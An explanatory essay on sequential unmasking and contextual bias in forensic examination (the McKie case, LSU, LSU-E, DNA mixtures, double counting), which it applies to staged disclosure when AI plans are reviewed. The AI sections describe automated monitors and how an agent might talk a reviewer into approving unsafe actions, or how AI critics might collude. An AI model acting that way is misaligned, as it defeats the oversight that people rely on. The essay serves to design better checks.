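# Sequential unmasking in forensic science and staged disclosure in AI plan review

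## Forensic comparison, case context and the review of AI plans

Sequential unmasking is a procedure in forensic science. An examiner comparing a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's fingerprint first studies the mark alone and writes down what it shows, and only then looks at the suspect's print. The procedure's inventors proposed it in 2008 because they worried that examiners who know what they are expected to find are more likely to find it. People who build AI systems have run into a similar problem. AI systems now draw up plans, which other AI systems or people check before they are carried out. A checker who reads the planner's reasons first may simply agree with them. The checker could instead record a judgement of the plan before reading the reasons. Forensic experience is the obvious place to look for evidence of whether this would help.

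### The McKie fingermark

In 1997 Shirley McKie, a Scottish police officer, was working on a murder investigation when fingerprint examiners wrongly identified a mark from the scene as her thumbprint. HuffPost UK's *Fingerprint Evidence is 'Not Infallible'* recounts that she was then accused of leaving the print there and lying about it. A public inquiry under Sir Anthony Campbell reported in 2011 and, according to the Open University, attributed the mistake to human error and inadequate procedures. The inquiry found no weakness in the theory of identifying people by their fingerprints. Its findings, as the Open University reports them, do not establish that knowledge of the case misled the examiners. The chief constable of Strathclyde apologised to McKie in 2012.

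The disputed mark, labelled Y7, is *trace evidence*, material from the crime scene whose source is in question. McKie's own print is *reference material*, a sample from a known person for comparison with the trace. Anything else an examiner might learn about such a case is *contextual information*, for instance that the print seems to belong to an officer on the team, that she denies leaving it, or that a colleague has already declared a match.

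Information is *task-relevant* if the examiner needs it to answer the question from the evidence. For a fingerprint comparison, *Biased and Biasing*, by the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror (2025), lists the ridge detail, the surface that held the mark and the technique used to lift it, but not a confession.

Competent examiners can disagree about whether two prints came from the same finger. A mark from a door frame can be partial or smeared, and the examiner has to decide which ridges are real, which differences are only distortion, and whether the remaining agreement is enough. Dror calls this room for judgement "forensic degrees of freedom", and argues that the more room there is, the more ways bias can enter. In *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020), official guidance for laboratories in England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator likewise describes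 the risk as low when results are clear, and higher when they are complex or of poor quality and the examiner has to rely on subjective opinion.

A similar problem arises with DNA mixtures, which contain genetic material from more than one person. The analyst has to work out which profiles could have produced the mixture. Dror warns that an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may interpret the mixture in a way that fits the suspect.

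The McKie inquiry recommended that courts treat fingerprint evidence as opinion, not fact. That is still the official Scottish position. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the Acquisition, Retention, Use and Destruction of Fingerprints* (2026) describes the evidence as "highly dependable" but still as opinion.

### Bias, dishonesty and random error

*Contextual bias* is a shift in a judgement that comes from information which should not affect it. The Regulator's example is a scientist in a police laboratory who knows that the detectives believe they have a strong suspect, or that the suspect has confessed. (The Regulator's formal definition is wider and takes in any influence of background information. The narrower sense is more useful, because some background, such as the surface a mark came from, ought to influence the examiner.)

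A biased judgement can still be correct. If a suspect who confessed did leave the mark, an examiner swayed by the confession reaches the right answer. Psychologists made a similar argument in the Open University's *CSI*. They agreed that context may influence examiners' decisions, but denied that this necessarily produces errors and called it premature to remove context from forensic analysis.

A good reply to this is that giving analysts context can lead a court to count the same evidence twice. Dror describes a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect, and whose reading of a DNA mixture is biased toward the suspect as a result. The court then hears the eyewitness and the DNA result as though they were separate evidence. Even when the analyst is right, the DNA result is worth less than it appears to be.

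All of this can happen without anyone lying. The 2011 inquiry found no evidence of a conspiracy by the police, although McKie's supporters had suspected one. A committee of the Scottish Parliament had earlier found "no basis to say" that the fingerprint officers had acted maliciously. The examiners' union, UNISON Scotland, had a stake in the matter, but its press release *Justice One inquiry exonerates experts* (2007) quotes the committee directly.

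Some bias in forensic work is deliberate. Dror cites an analysis that found firearms examiners knowingly failing to report conclusions that would have ruled out a match. But he considers unintended bias the bigger concern, because it affects honest and capable people who mostly do not notice it. He says that resolving to be objective does not cure it and can make it worse. If he is right, appeals to integrity will do little, and a laboratory has to control what its examiners know.

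Contextual bias also differs from random error. A tired examiner may miss a feature they would have caught the next day. Such mistakes follow no pattern, and a second examiner has a fair chance of catching them. Bias shifts judgments in a consistent direction, and it can affect everyone who has the same information. A second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion and everything it was based on may therefore repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it.

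Laboratories call the second examination verification, but the second examiner is often not fully independent of the first. The Regulator gives the example of a colleague who asks someone to "quickly check this match". In April 2024 a circuit court in Multnomah County, Oregon, barred the prosecution from telling the jury that another firearms examiner had verified a conclusion. Dror reports that the court did so because the verifier knew the earlier result before starting. The usual remedy is *blind verification*, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, but it isn't universal. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner noted in 2026 that the disclosure rules give defence fingerprint experts full access, so they cannot examine the evidence blind.

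### Five levels of biasing information

The confession and the colleague's opinion both come from outside the evidence, but biasing information also reaches examiners by other routes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) sorts the routes into five levels, building on an earlier four-level scheme. Some of the examples below come from the paper, and others are illustrative.

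| Level | Route | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The trace evidence itself | A handwriting examiner cannot help reading the threat in a threatening letter |
| 2 | Reference material | The suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile |
| 3 | Case information | A confession or a criminal record |
| 4 | Expectations from experience | Most comparisons of this kind have ended in a match |
| 5 | Organisation and culture | The laboratory belongs to the police force that made the arrest |

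Dror's later list of eight keeps these five and adds training, personal factors such as beliefs and ideology, and the general workings of human cognition.

A laboratory's options depend on the level. Case information is the easiest to deal with, since a fingerprint examiner can do the job without knowing about a suspect's criminal record. According to research that Dror cites, more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history. To control what reaches the examiner, the laboratory can appoint a *case manager*, who knows the whole case and decides what the examiner sees and when. Expectations and organisational loyalties are harder to manage, because examiners bring them to every case and a case manager cannot withhold them. Information inside the trace evidence often cannot be separated from it.

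An examiner needs reference material, such as a suspect's fingerprint, to make a comparison, but seeing it can also bias them through a kind of circular reasoning. Suppose an examiner studies the suspect's print first and notices that a ridge forks near the centre. The examiner then looks for a fork in the same place in a smudged mark from the scene, decides that a blur there is probably one, and counts it as a point of agreement, even though the suspect's print influenced that reading of the blur.

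The examiner cannot make the comparison without the print, so sequential unmasking changes when the examiner sees it.

### Proposers, evaluators and the open agency model

In the AI setting, a *proposer* is an AI system that produces a plan. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or another AI system, judges the plan before anyone acts on it, and another system or person carries it out. The proposer can also supply a *rationale*, its reasons for the plan as distinct from the steps. In a plan to move a company's customer records to a new server, for example, the steps might be to copy the records, redirect the website and delete the originals. The rationale might be that the old server is failing and that the proposer has already checked the copy for completeness.

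The same division of labour is already in everyday use on a smaller scale, for single actions rather than long plans. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, an AI agent writes software and runs commands on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that in August 2026 the company made automated review the standard setting on several of its subscription plans. Instead of the tool asking the user each time, a separate check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones.

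Eric Drexler made the general case for dividing the work this way in a 2023 essay written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Much of the earlier writing about AI risk had imagined what he calls a unitary agent, a single powerful system that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on plans that humans might never see. Drexler proposed an "open agency" as the better model for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. People state a goal, several AI systems generate competing plans, and other systems criticise and compare them. Most of the plans are discarded. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while further systems monitor the results.

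His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) names four roles (proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing) and assigns choosing to humans with AI advisers. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this pattern, which he doesn't claim to have invented, with ordinary institutions, where planning teams generate options, decision-makers pick one and operational units carry it out within a budget.

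Drexler divides the work between roles, and he says explicitly that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of them. Separating the roles therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks, because one model could be both proposer and evaluator, with the same blind spots in each role. To address this, he wants many critics with different histories and opposed objectives, and narrow channels of communication between them, so that it would be hard for the systems to collude.

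### What an evaluator should see

Collusion is fairly hard to achieve, however, and a check can fail without it. The evaluator may simply read the proposer's argument, find it convincing, and adopt any mistaken premise it rests on. Two systems then appear to have endorsed the plan, but only one line of reasoning supports it, much as when a verifier has been told about the match.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes Anthropic's automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The agent might claim, for example, that "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a reviewer might accept the claim even if it were false.

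Hiding the commentary does not make an evaluator strict, though. An engineer at Anthropic, describing a different system with separate planning, building and evaluating agents, reported that AI agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre. A separate evaluator was easier to make sceptical, but in early runs it was still too generous. It would find a real fault, then conclude that it was minor and approve the work anyway. The evaluator needed several rounds of correction, and withholding the rationale would not have fixed this weakness.

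An evaluator who never sees the reasons has the opposite problem. In the server example, "delete the originals" looks reckless to someone who does not know that the proposer has checked the copy. Anthropic ran into broadly similar problems. Its check is also not given the results of the agent's earlier steps, so it cannot distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up. The company also tried a version that received only the proposed actions, and it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The relevant missing information was the user's request, not the agent's rationale, so this is only indirect evidence about rationales, but it does show that an action can look worse than it is when seen without context.

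Drexler expects proposers to explain their plans, and thinks poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. His two main essays on the model leave open whether an evaluator should read the explanation before or after forming a view of the plan.

*Staged disclosure* would settle that order by having the evaluator read the plan and record a judgement before seeing the rationale. This partly resembles sequential unmasking. The evaluator may need the rationale, as a forensic examiner needs the suspect's fingerprint. Unlike a fingerprint, however, a rationale is an argument, and it comes from the system whose plan is under review. It may also contain factual claims, such as the one about the checked copy, that the evaluator should verify before relying on them.

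The value of recording a judgement first depends on whether it improves the result and what drawbacks it has. The result could mean the *first record*, which is the judgement the evaluator or examiner writes down before seeing the withheld information, or the *final judgement*, which is the conclusion they give once they have seen everything they are going to see. An examiner might write a careful, unbiased note about a smudged mark, then look at the suspect's print and declare a match as readily as they would have without writing the note. A defence lawyer or an auditor could still use the note to see what had changed, but it would help the suspect only if someone actually looked. The procedure also requires a laboratory to find extra hours and often an extra person to manage the file. An evaluator of AI plans may use its first judgement to object to problems that one sentence of the rationale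 would have cleared up.

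## How sequential unmasking works and how it was revised

Sequential unmasking began as a proposed protocol for forensic DNA laboratories. Krane, Ford and colleagues described it in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), after a two-day meeting in Washington in December 2007, and urged every such laboratory to adopt it immediately.

The protocol splits the job between a case manager and an analyst. The case manager decides what to test and how, and can supervise the laboratory work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. These decisions require case information because, for instance, the material under a stain can determine how the laboratory should extract the DNA. The analyst then interprets the profile without the case information, which is mostly unnecessary at that stage.

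### The 2008 protocol on an invented DNA mixture

Suppose a laboratory has a swab from a sexual assault case. A DNA test reads locations on the genome where people tend to differ. At each location a person has two *alleles*, or variants, one from each parent, and the two can be the same. Laboratories label alleles with numbers. Real tests read many locations, but this example uses three, called A, B and C.

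The analyst starts with the swab alone and determines the alleles. A has four (12, 14, 15 and 17) and B has three (8, 11 and 13). C has clear signals at 20 and 23 and a faint one at 22. The faint signal could be a real allele from someone who left very little DNA, or it could be an artefact, because the copying step in a DNA test often produces a small false signal one number below a real one. The analyst records it as unresolved.

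The next step is to determine the number of contributors. Nobody has more than two alleles at a location, so the four at A must come from at least two people. None of the results requires a third.

The analyst also has to consider *dropout*, where the test fails to detect an allele that is really there. This can happen with small or degraded samples. The signals at A and B are strong, so the analyst judges dropout unlikely there. C is a longer stretch of DNA, which breaks down more easily, so the test could well have missed an allele there.

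The analyst then writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person. Anyone with a 16 at location A, for example, is out.

The case manager reveals the victim's profile only at this point. Everyone expects her DNA to be on the swab, so it makes sense to account for it before looking for anyone else's.

| Location | Alleles on the swab | Victim | What the other person could have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
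| A | 12, 14, 15, 17 | 12, 15 | 14 and 17 |
| B | 8, 11, 13 | 8, 11 | 13, together with 8, 11 or a second 13 |
| C | 20, 23, perhaps 22 | 20, 23 | Undetermined |

At B the other person must have supplied the 13, but their second allele could be the same as one of the victim's. At C the victim's alleles account for both clear signals, so the analyst can't say anything firm about the other person. The analyst records all of this as a second list of who could be included.

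Before anyone looks at a suspect, the laboratory also calculates how common the possible profiles are. Suppose that in the relevant population 10% of the alleles at A are 14s and 20% are 17s. If people inherit their two alleles independently, the chance that a random person has one of each is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. At B, let the frequencies of 13, 8 and 11 be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The three possible combinations then add up to 0.1² + (2 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.11. Location C doesn't narrow things down, so the combined figure is 0.04 × 0.11 = 0.0044, or about one person in 230. (With more locations the figure would usually be far smaller.)

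Then the case manager reveals the suspect's profile: 14 and 17 at A, 11 and 13 at B, 22 and 24 at C. The profile fits the list, and the laboratory reports the figure it has already calculated.

Now suppose the analyst had seen the suspect's profile at the start. The faint 22 looks like the suspect's allele, and the absence of a 24 looks like dropout, so location C seems to support a match. If one allele in twenty at C is a 22, just under 10% of people have at least one. Including C then changes the figure from one in 230 to about one in 2,300, which makes the same swab appear to be ten times stronger evidence against the suspect. Krane and colleagues warned that bias can make the usual frequency statistics misleading in this way.

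They also warned about false inclusions. A different suspect might have 14 and 17 at A but 9 and 13 at B. The first record excludes this person, because the swab shows no 9 and the analyst had judged dropout unlikely at B. An analyst who knew about the 9 from the start might have been more willing to think the test had missed it.

Laboratories already interpret mixtures without a suspect when they search a DNA database for an unknown offender. Krane and colleagues cited these searches as proof that the protocol was feasible, but they had no comparable proof that it would make results more accurate. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist at West Virginia University, shared their worry about bias but replied that nobody knew how common it was in DNA analysis. He wrote that a laboratory could adopt the protocol and still not know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues agreed that research was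 necessary, but thought it would be foolish to assume in the meantime that DNA analysts were immune to bias.

### The 2015 limits on changing the first record

The 2008 letter doesn't specify what should happen if the analyst has second thoughts after seeing the suspect's profile. Dror and colleagues, including four of the original authors, explained in their 2015 letter that sequential unmasking let examiners change anything in their first analysis, as often as they liked, as long as they documented the changes. The analyst in the swab case could therefore look at the suspect's profile, decide that the faint 22 was a real allele after all, and document the change.

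Dror and colleagues thought this was too loose, because a note makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. But they didn't want to forbid revision, because examiners sometimes notice a genuine oversight when they see the suspect's sample. They proposed *linear sequential unmasking* (LSU), which keeps the rule that the examiner works from the evidence to the suspect and adds limits on what the examiner may change afterwards.

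They proposed several possible limits, which are easiest to compare using one example. An examiner marks twelve features in a smudged fingermark, then sees the suspect's print and wants to add two features and delete one.

A laboratory could cap the number of changes, either at a fixed number or at a proportion of the analysis. A 10% cap would allow this examiner one change. Such a cap is easy to audit but rather crude, because one change to a crucial feature might turn an exclusion into a match, while an examiner who had made three innocent mistakes could correct only one.

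Another option is to allow additions but no deletions. The examiner could add the two features but would have to leave the unwanted one in the record, where it might count against a match. This rule helps if the worry is that examiners will discard inconvenient details. It does much less to prevent circular reasoning, because it still lets the examiner add a feature read into a blur after seeing the suspect's print.

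The option that Dror and colleagues discussed at most length depends on the examiner's confidence. The examiner rates each judgement when first recording it, using a score, a verbal description or a colour (they suggest green for certainty, yellow for low certainty and red for questionable). Tentative judgements are then fairly easy to revise, because the examiner can show that they were tentative all along. A change to a confident judgement gets more scrutiny. The laboratory might require another examiner to review the change blind, or might prohibit it. If our examiner rated the feature green, they should not be able to delete it on their own.

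The laboratory can also use the ratings to identify risky marks before the suspect's print arrives. If most of a mark's features are yellow or red, several examiners can assess it independently and then agree on a reading. A reviewer can later count how many judgements changed at each level of confidence.

However, the confidence rule gives examiners the most freedom where bias is most likely. Krane and colleagues had written that expectations are most likely to distort results when the data are ambiguous, and a careful examiner will rate ambiguous features as questionable. In the swab case, the analyst recorded the 22 as unresolved, so changing it would look quite reasonable. Having several examiners agree on a reading beforehand would help, but Dror and colleagues offered that as an option for difficult cases, not as a standard step. An examiner could also learn to rate everything low to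 keep their options open.

Their letter gives no figure for the cap and no threshold for high confidence. Two laboratories could both say they use LSU while one forbids a change that the other allows. Anyone assessing a laboratory's use of LSU needs to know which revision rule it chose.

### The 2021 extension to other forensic work

LSU was designed for comparing evidence such as fingerprints, firearms or handwriting. A pathologist investigating a death usually has no suspect's sample to set aside until later, but may still hear the police theory before the autopsy. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka of Towson University published *LSU-Expanded* (LSU-E), meant for any branch of forensic science. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) lists pathology, crime scene investigation and digital forensics among the fields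 that LSU had not suited.

LSU-E also aimed to make decisions more consistent, even where there is no bias. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts examined the same prints twice and reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. A fixed order of work could plausibly reduce some of that variation, since people who start from different information may reach different conclusions.

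Under LSU-E the laboratory or the examiner decides in advance what information to use and in what order. The evidence itself always comes first. Three criteria determine the order of everything else. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, an American research centre known as CSAFE, defines them in a short guide for practitioners, CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025):

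- *Biasing power* is how strongly the information might push an analyst toward a particular conclusion.
- *Objectivity* concerns how far different analysts could take the same information to mean different things. The less room there is for this, the more objective it is.
- *Relevance* is how essential the information is to the task.

The examiner should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that a pathologist should therefore examine the body before hearing anything else. Dror applies the same principle outside the laboratory. He thinks a detective should watch the camera footage before reading the witness statements, and jurors should hear a recording before they see a transcript, because the transcript primes them to hear particular words.

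The three criteria agree in these examples, but they can conflict, as they do for a suspect's fingerprint. The fingerprint is essential to a comparison, which favors examining it early, but it is also strongly biasing, which favors examining it late. LSU had already resolved this conflict for comparisons by putting the trace evidence before the reference material. Other work may have no such rule. Dror advises examiners to keep information that is very relevant and only slightly biasing, and says that slightly relevant but extremely biasing information may call for a different decision. He gives no method for weighing the cases in between.

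George Floyd died in 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck for nine minutes. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy chose not to watch the widely circulated video first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor* responding to Dror and Kukucka, argued that this was a bad mistake. They wrote that the circumstances of a death in custody are "a pivotal starting point" for the autopsy and that nobody should hide or ignore them at any stage. The autopsy found no obvious airway injury of the kind that strangulation causes, but it did find fentanyl and heart disease. A pathologist who had only the body to go on could easily have attributed the death to them.

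A defender of LSU-E could answer that the pathologist would still watch such a video after examining the body and recording the findings. This has some merit, but delay has a drawback in an autopsy, because what a pathologist looks for depends partly on what they think may have happened, and they cannot repeat the whole examination from the start. According to Freeman and Strömmer, Dror and Kukucka had themselves recognised that holding back some information can impede the investigation of a death in custody.

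Freeman and Strömmer also suggested testing which details are biasing by changing the identities and keeping the other facts. They imagined a large, muscular Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman in handcuffs while a crowd begs him to stop. If people would readily call that a homicide, but hesitate when a police officer does the same thing to a large Black man, the identities are affecting their judgement. The kneeling matters in both versions, so by this test the investigator needs to know about the restraint but may not need to know the dead man's race.

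Dror and Kukucka want investigators to look at a crime scene before they receive any contextual information about it. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on how investigators work, finds it unclear how anyone would do this in practice. It recommends guidelines for briefing investigators in neutral terms and a systematic record of what investigators learn before and during the examination. These measures are weaker than LSU-E, but a police force could introduce them without working out how to withhold contextual information from its own investigators.

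### The 2022 worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues thought laboratories might find LSU-E too vague to use, so they produced a worksheet to make it more concrete. The worksheet is mainly for case managers and the staff who receive incoming evidence. For each piece of information, the user writes down what it is and where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and describes how the laboratory will limit any harm.

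Low ratings are better, so two of the scales are reversed, with a 5 meaning highly subjective on one and completely irrelevant on the other. The worksheet below concerns a smudged mark from a burglary. The case and comments are invented, but the ratings are those Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for the standard comparison of a crime-scene sample with a suspect's.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
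| Information | The suspect's fingerprints |
| Source | A detective's request for a comparison |
| Biasing power | 4 |
| Subjectivity | 4 |
| Irrelevance | 1 |
| Reasons for the ratings | The examiner cannot make a comparison without the prints, but seeing them could change which ridges the examiner reads in the smudge |
| Plan | The case manager holds the prints until the examiner has marked up the smudge, rated each feature for confidence and filed the record. The examiner justifies any later change in writing |

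A confession gets 5 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, so the case manager should keep it from the examiner. Another examiner's conclusion about the same prints gets 4, 3 and 5, in the same order. The crime-scene mark itself gets 1, 3 and 1, although its subjectivity could rise to 5 if the mark is of poor quality.

When an examiner searches a fingerprint database, the software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and the ranking can influence the examiner's comparison. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate this output 4, 4 and 3. They suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before passing them on. The main examiner sees the original ranking only after analysing the shuffled list, and must document and justify any change of mind. Quigley-McBride and colleagues include a similar plan in a worked example based on the information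 that FBI examiners had when they wrongly linked the Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings.

The authors suggest that a laboratory might set cut-off scores, so that an examiner never receives anything rated above a certain value. They don't specify the values and concede that universal ones would be hard to establish. The sample worksheet shows one reason why. A rule against anything with a biasing power of 4 or more would exclude confessions, but also the suspect's fingerprints, which the examiner needs for the comparison. A workable cut-off would have to combine biasing power with relevance, which brings back the question of how to weigh one against the other.

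Who fills in the form also matters. Quigley-McBride and colleagues would allow either the intake manager or every analyst on the case to do it. But an analyst who rates a confession for biasing power has already read it. CSAFE's guide says the method still works at any point in an analyst's workflow, though ideally someone applies it earlier. That seems too optimistic for irrelevant information. If Dror is right that good intentions don't cure bias, an analyst who fills in the form after seeing such information is mostly producing a record for others.

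That record could still be valuable in court. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. They see this as a benefit because it rewards good practice. But if the procedures don't make the expert's conclusion more reliable, the worksheet would make jurors more confident in testimony that was no better than before.

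### Blinding, blind verification and evidence line-ups

Sequential unmasking and blinding are different methods, but the 2008 protocol uses both. It blinds analysts to case information they never need, and withholds the reference profiles until they need them. People sometimes confuse the two methods, understandably. In a commentary on Lockhart and Satya-Murti's *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease*, one of the researchers who developed LSU objected that the article had mistakenly equated them. Laboratories can also combine either method with other safeguards, each of which addresses a different source of bias.

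| Safeguard | How it works | What it can block | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total blinding | The examiner never receives the information | The influence of a confession or criminal record | The influence of anything the examiner needs, such as the suspect's sample |
| Case manager | One person reads the whole file and controls what the examiner sees | Case information that arrives with the evidence | Anything the manager lets slip |
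| Sequential unmasking | The examiner records a reading of the trace evidence before seeing reference material | The suspect's influence on the first record | The suspect's influence on the final judgement |
| Blind verification | A second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first conclusion | Deference to a colleague | Other biasing information that both examiners have |
| Evidence line-up | The examiner compares the trace evidence with several samples and does not know which is the suspect's | The expectation that one particular sample will match | A general readiness to find a match |

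Sequential unmasking is the only one of these designed to protect the first record from information the examiner will use later, but it may not protect the final judgement. In early tests of related procedures, controlling the order of information did not help much. Sequencing failed to protect 308 laypeople from bias in *Bias is persistent*, and participants in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the context they received afterwards.

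Blinding is simpler where it is possible. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* says that, intuitively, the most effective way to avoid bias from a piece of information is not to have it. But somebody in the laboratory often needs it. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes how a Dutch fingerprint unit deals with this. One examiner, the only one who knows the case, assesses the quality of each mark and decides how much effort to put into the search. That examiner needs the context to set priorities. For example, if an attacker fled a flat through the front door, a mark in blood in the hallway outside is worth more effort than a mark on the inside of the door. The examiners who then work on the mark see little beyond a case number and the name of the submitting unit. They also don't handle marks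 from their own region, so they are less likely to have heard about the case.

The Dutch arrangement is close to the case manager model and has the same weakness, which is that the person who knows everything has to deal with people who should know very little. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers would leak information by accident, and suggested an "information firewall" between them and the analysts. But a firewall would not correct the case manager's own biases. If the manager is convinced that the suspect is guilty and submits only the most promising samples for testing, the court will get one-sided evidence even if the analyst interprets every sample perfectly.

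Blind verification takes place after the first examiner has finished. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* found only one empirical study of how verification works in firearms examination. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher when they did not know the first examiner's conclusion. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status. More disagreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy, since the blind examiner could be wrong. Blind verification also does not prevent bias from a confession that both examiners have read, or from a suspect's print that both studied before the mark.

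An *evidence line-up*, also called the filler-control method, works like an eyewitness line-up. The examiner compares the crime-scene mark with the suspect's print and at least one "filler", a print known not to match. The examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so can't easily favour it even after hearing that the suspect confessed. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows for certain that the examiner has made an error, which it can rarely know in ordinary casework.

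A substantial drawback of the filler-control method is that it can reduce correct matches as well as false ones. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 347 undergraduates watched a short training video and then judged eight sets of fingerprints. Some compared each crime-scene print with a single suspect's print, which is the standard method, and others with a line-up of one suspect's print and three fillers. When the suspect was innocent, students wrongly matched the suspect's print 35.7% of the time with the standard method and 13.2% with the line-up. When the suspect was the source, correct matches fell from 67.7% with the standard method to 38.5% with the line-up.

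The line-up hadn't made the students more cautious. When the suspect was innocent, they chose a filler 60.1% of the time and said "no match" only 26.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for "no match" under the standard method. Most of the false matches had moved to fillers, who were in no danger of prosecution, so an innocent suspect still benefited. But Rath and colleagues also found that the line-up made "no match" answers less accurate, which weakens the evidence that could clear someone. They had hoped that telling students about their filler errors would reduce overconfidence, but it didn't in this experiment or in a second one with forensic science students. Professional examiners would presumably make far fewer errors than people with a few minutes of training, so the size of the trade-off in a working laboratory is uncertain.

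A line-up also does not set the order in which the examiner works. An examiner could study all four prints first and then look for their features in the smudged mark. To prevent this, a laboratory would have to combine the line-up with sequential unmasking and have the examiner record a reading of the mark before receiving any of the four prints.

None of these safeguards deals well with bias that comes from the trace evidence itself, such as the words of a threatening letter or a bite mark that shows the crime was violent. Sequential unmasking does not protect against this bias, because it requires the examiner to start with the trace evidence.

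Sometimes a laboratory can divide the evidence. For example, a case manager could give a handwriting examiner isolated words from the letter, though this risks losing spacing and other features that help to identify a writer. In Dror's medical example, a pathologist performing an autopsy can't avoid seeing the dead person's race, but a pathologist can assess X-rays or scans without knowing it and judge from them whether the injuries are consistent with a fall.

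## The theoretical case for controlling the order of information

Supporters of sequential unmasking make three arguments, about circular reasoning, courts counting the same evidence twice, and the power of first impressions. The arguments are easy to confuse because each begins with an examiner who knows something about the case. But they support different remedies, and the argument about double counting has little to do with the order of information.

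### Circular reasoning

An examiner can reason in a circle just from seeing the suspect's print, even without knowing of a confession or criminal record. For example, the examiner may see a fork in a blurred part of the crime-scene print because the suspect's print has one.

An invented example illustrates the damage. Suppose a smudged mark has four unclear spots, and an examiner reads them before seeing the suspect's print. If the suspect left the mark, each spot agrees with the print 90% of the time. If someone else left it, each spot agrees 30% of the time. Agreement at one spot is therefore three times as likely if the suspect left the mark. This figure is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. If the spots are independent, agreement at all four has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

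Now suppose the examiner studies the suspect's print first. Some of the blurs start to look like that print regardless of who made the mark, so the chance that each feature agrees rises to 95% if the suspect is the source and 60% if not. Each agreement is now worth only about 1.6, and all four together are worth about 6. The examiner will probably still treat them as worth 81, because four matching features look the same however the examiner found them.

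Sequencing protects the first record from circular reasoning. The FBI moved toward sequencing after it misidentified Brandon Mayfield. According to a report that Dror quotes, the laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of official findings about circular reasoning in that case.

The protection has limits. William Thompson, who co-signed the 2008 letter, writes in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011) that the procedure may be feasible only for work like DNA analysis, where the analyst can list the characteristics of possible contributors in advance. Even there, the analyst may have to look at the suspect's profile to estimate the probability that the test would have missed one of the suspect's alleles. The analyst makes that estimate after the reveal, so the first record does not protect it.

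### Double counting

The argument about double counting is easiest to follow in odds. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

Suppose a court wants to know whether a suspect left a mark, and starts at even odds (1:1). The suspect's confession has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the mark has a likelihood ratio of 10. The correct odds are 1 × 4 × 10, or 40:1.

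If the examiner knows about the confession and counts it when assessing the mark, the reported strength of the mark becomes 4 × 10 = 40. The court then hears the confession too and multiplies by 4 again, which gives odds of 160:1. It concludes there is a 1 in 161 chance that someone else left the mark, when the correct figure is 1 in 41. The court could avoid this mistake if it knew the examiner had already counted the confession, but the report looks like independent evidence.

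The inflation grows when several experts know about one another's results. Dror, Morgan and colleagues, in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, give the example of a bite-mark examiner who knows that DNA from the bite matched the suspect. Adding a second trace, also worth 10, to the earlier numerical example makes the correct odds 400:1. The first examiner still reports 40. The second counts the confession and the first report as well as the trace, and reports 10 × 4 × 40 = 1,600. A court that multiplies the confession and both reports together gets 4 × 40 × 1,600, or 256,000:1.

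Real examiners presumably don't give full weight to everything they hear. But Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2022), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, found that even minor biases at an early stage could compound into large ones in the final determination of guilt. They applied the odds form of Bayes' rule to results from earlier studies and ran simulations where no experiments existed.

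Thompson thinks something similar may have happened to Josiah Sutton, who was wrongly convicted of rape in Texas. The victim identified Sutton, and a DNA analyst who knew about the identification before running the test reported that he could not be excluded as a contributor to a mixed sample. The victim learned of this result before testifying. Later DNA testing excluded Sutton.

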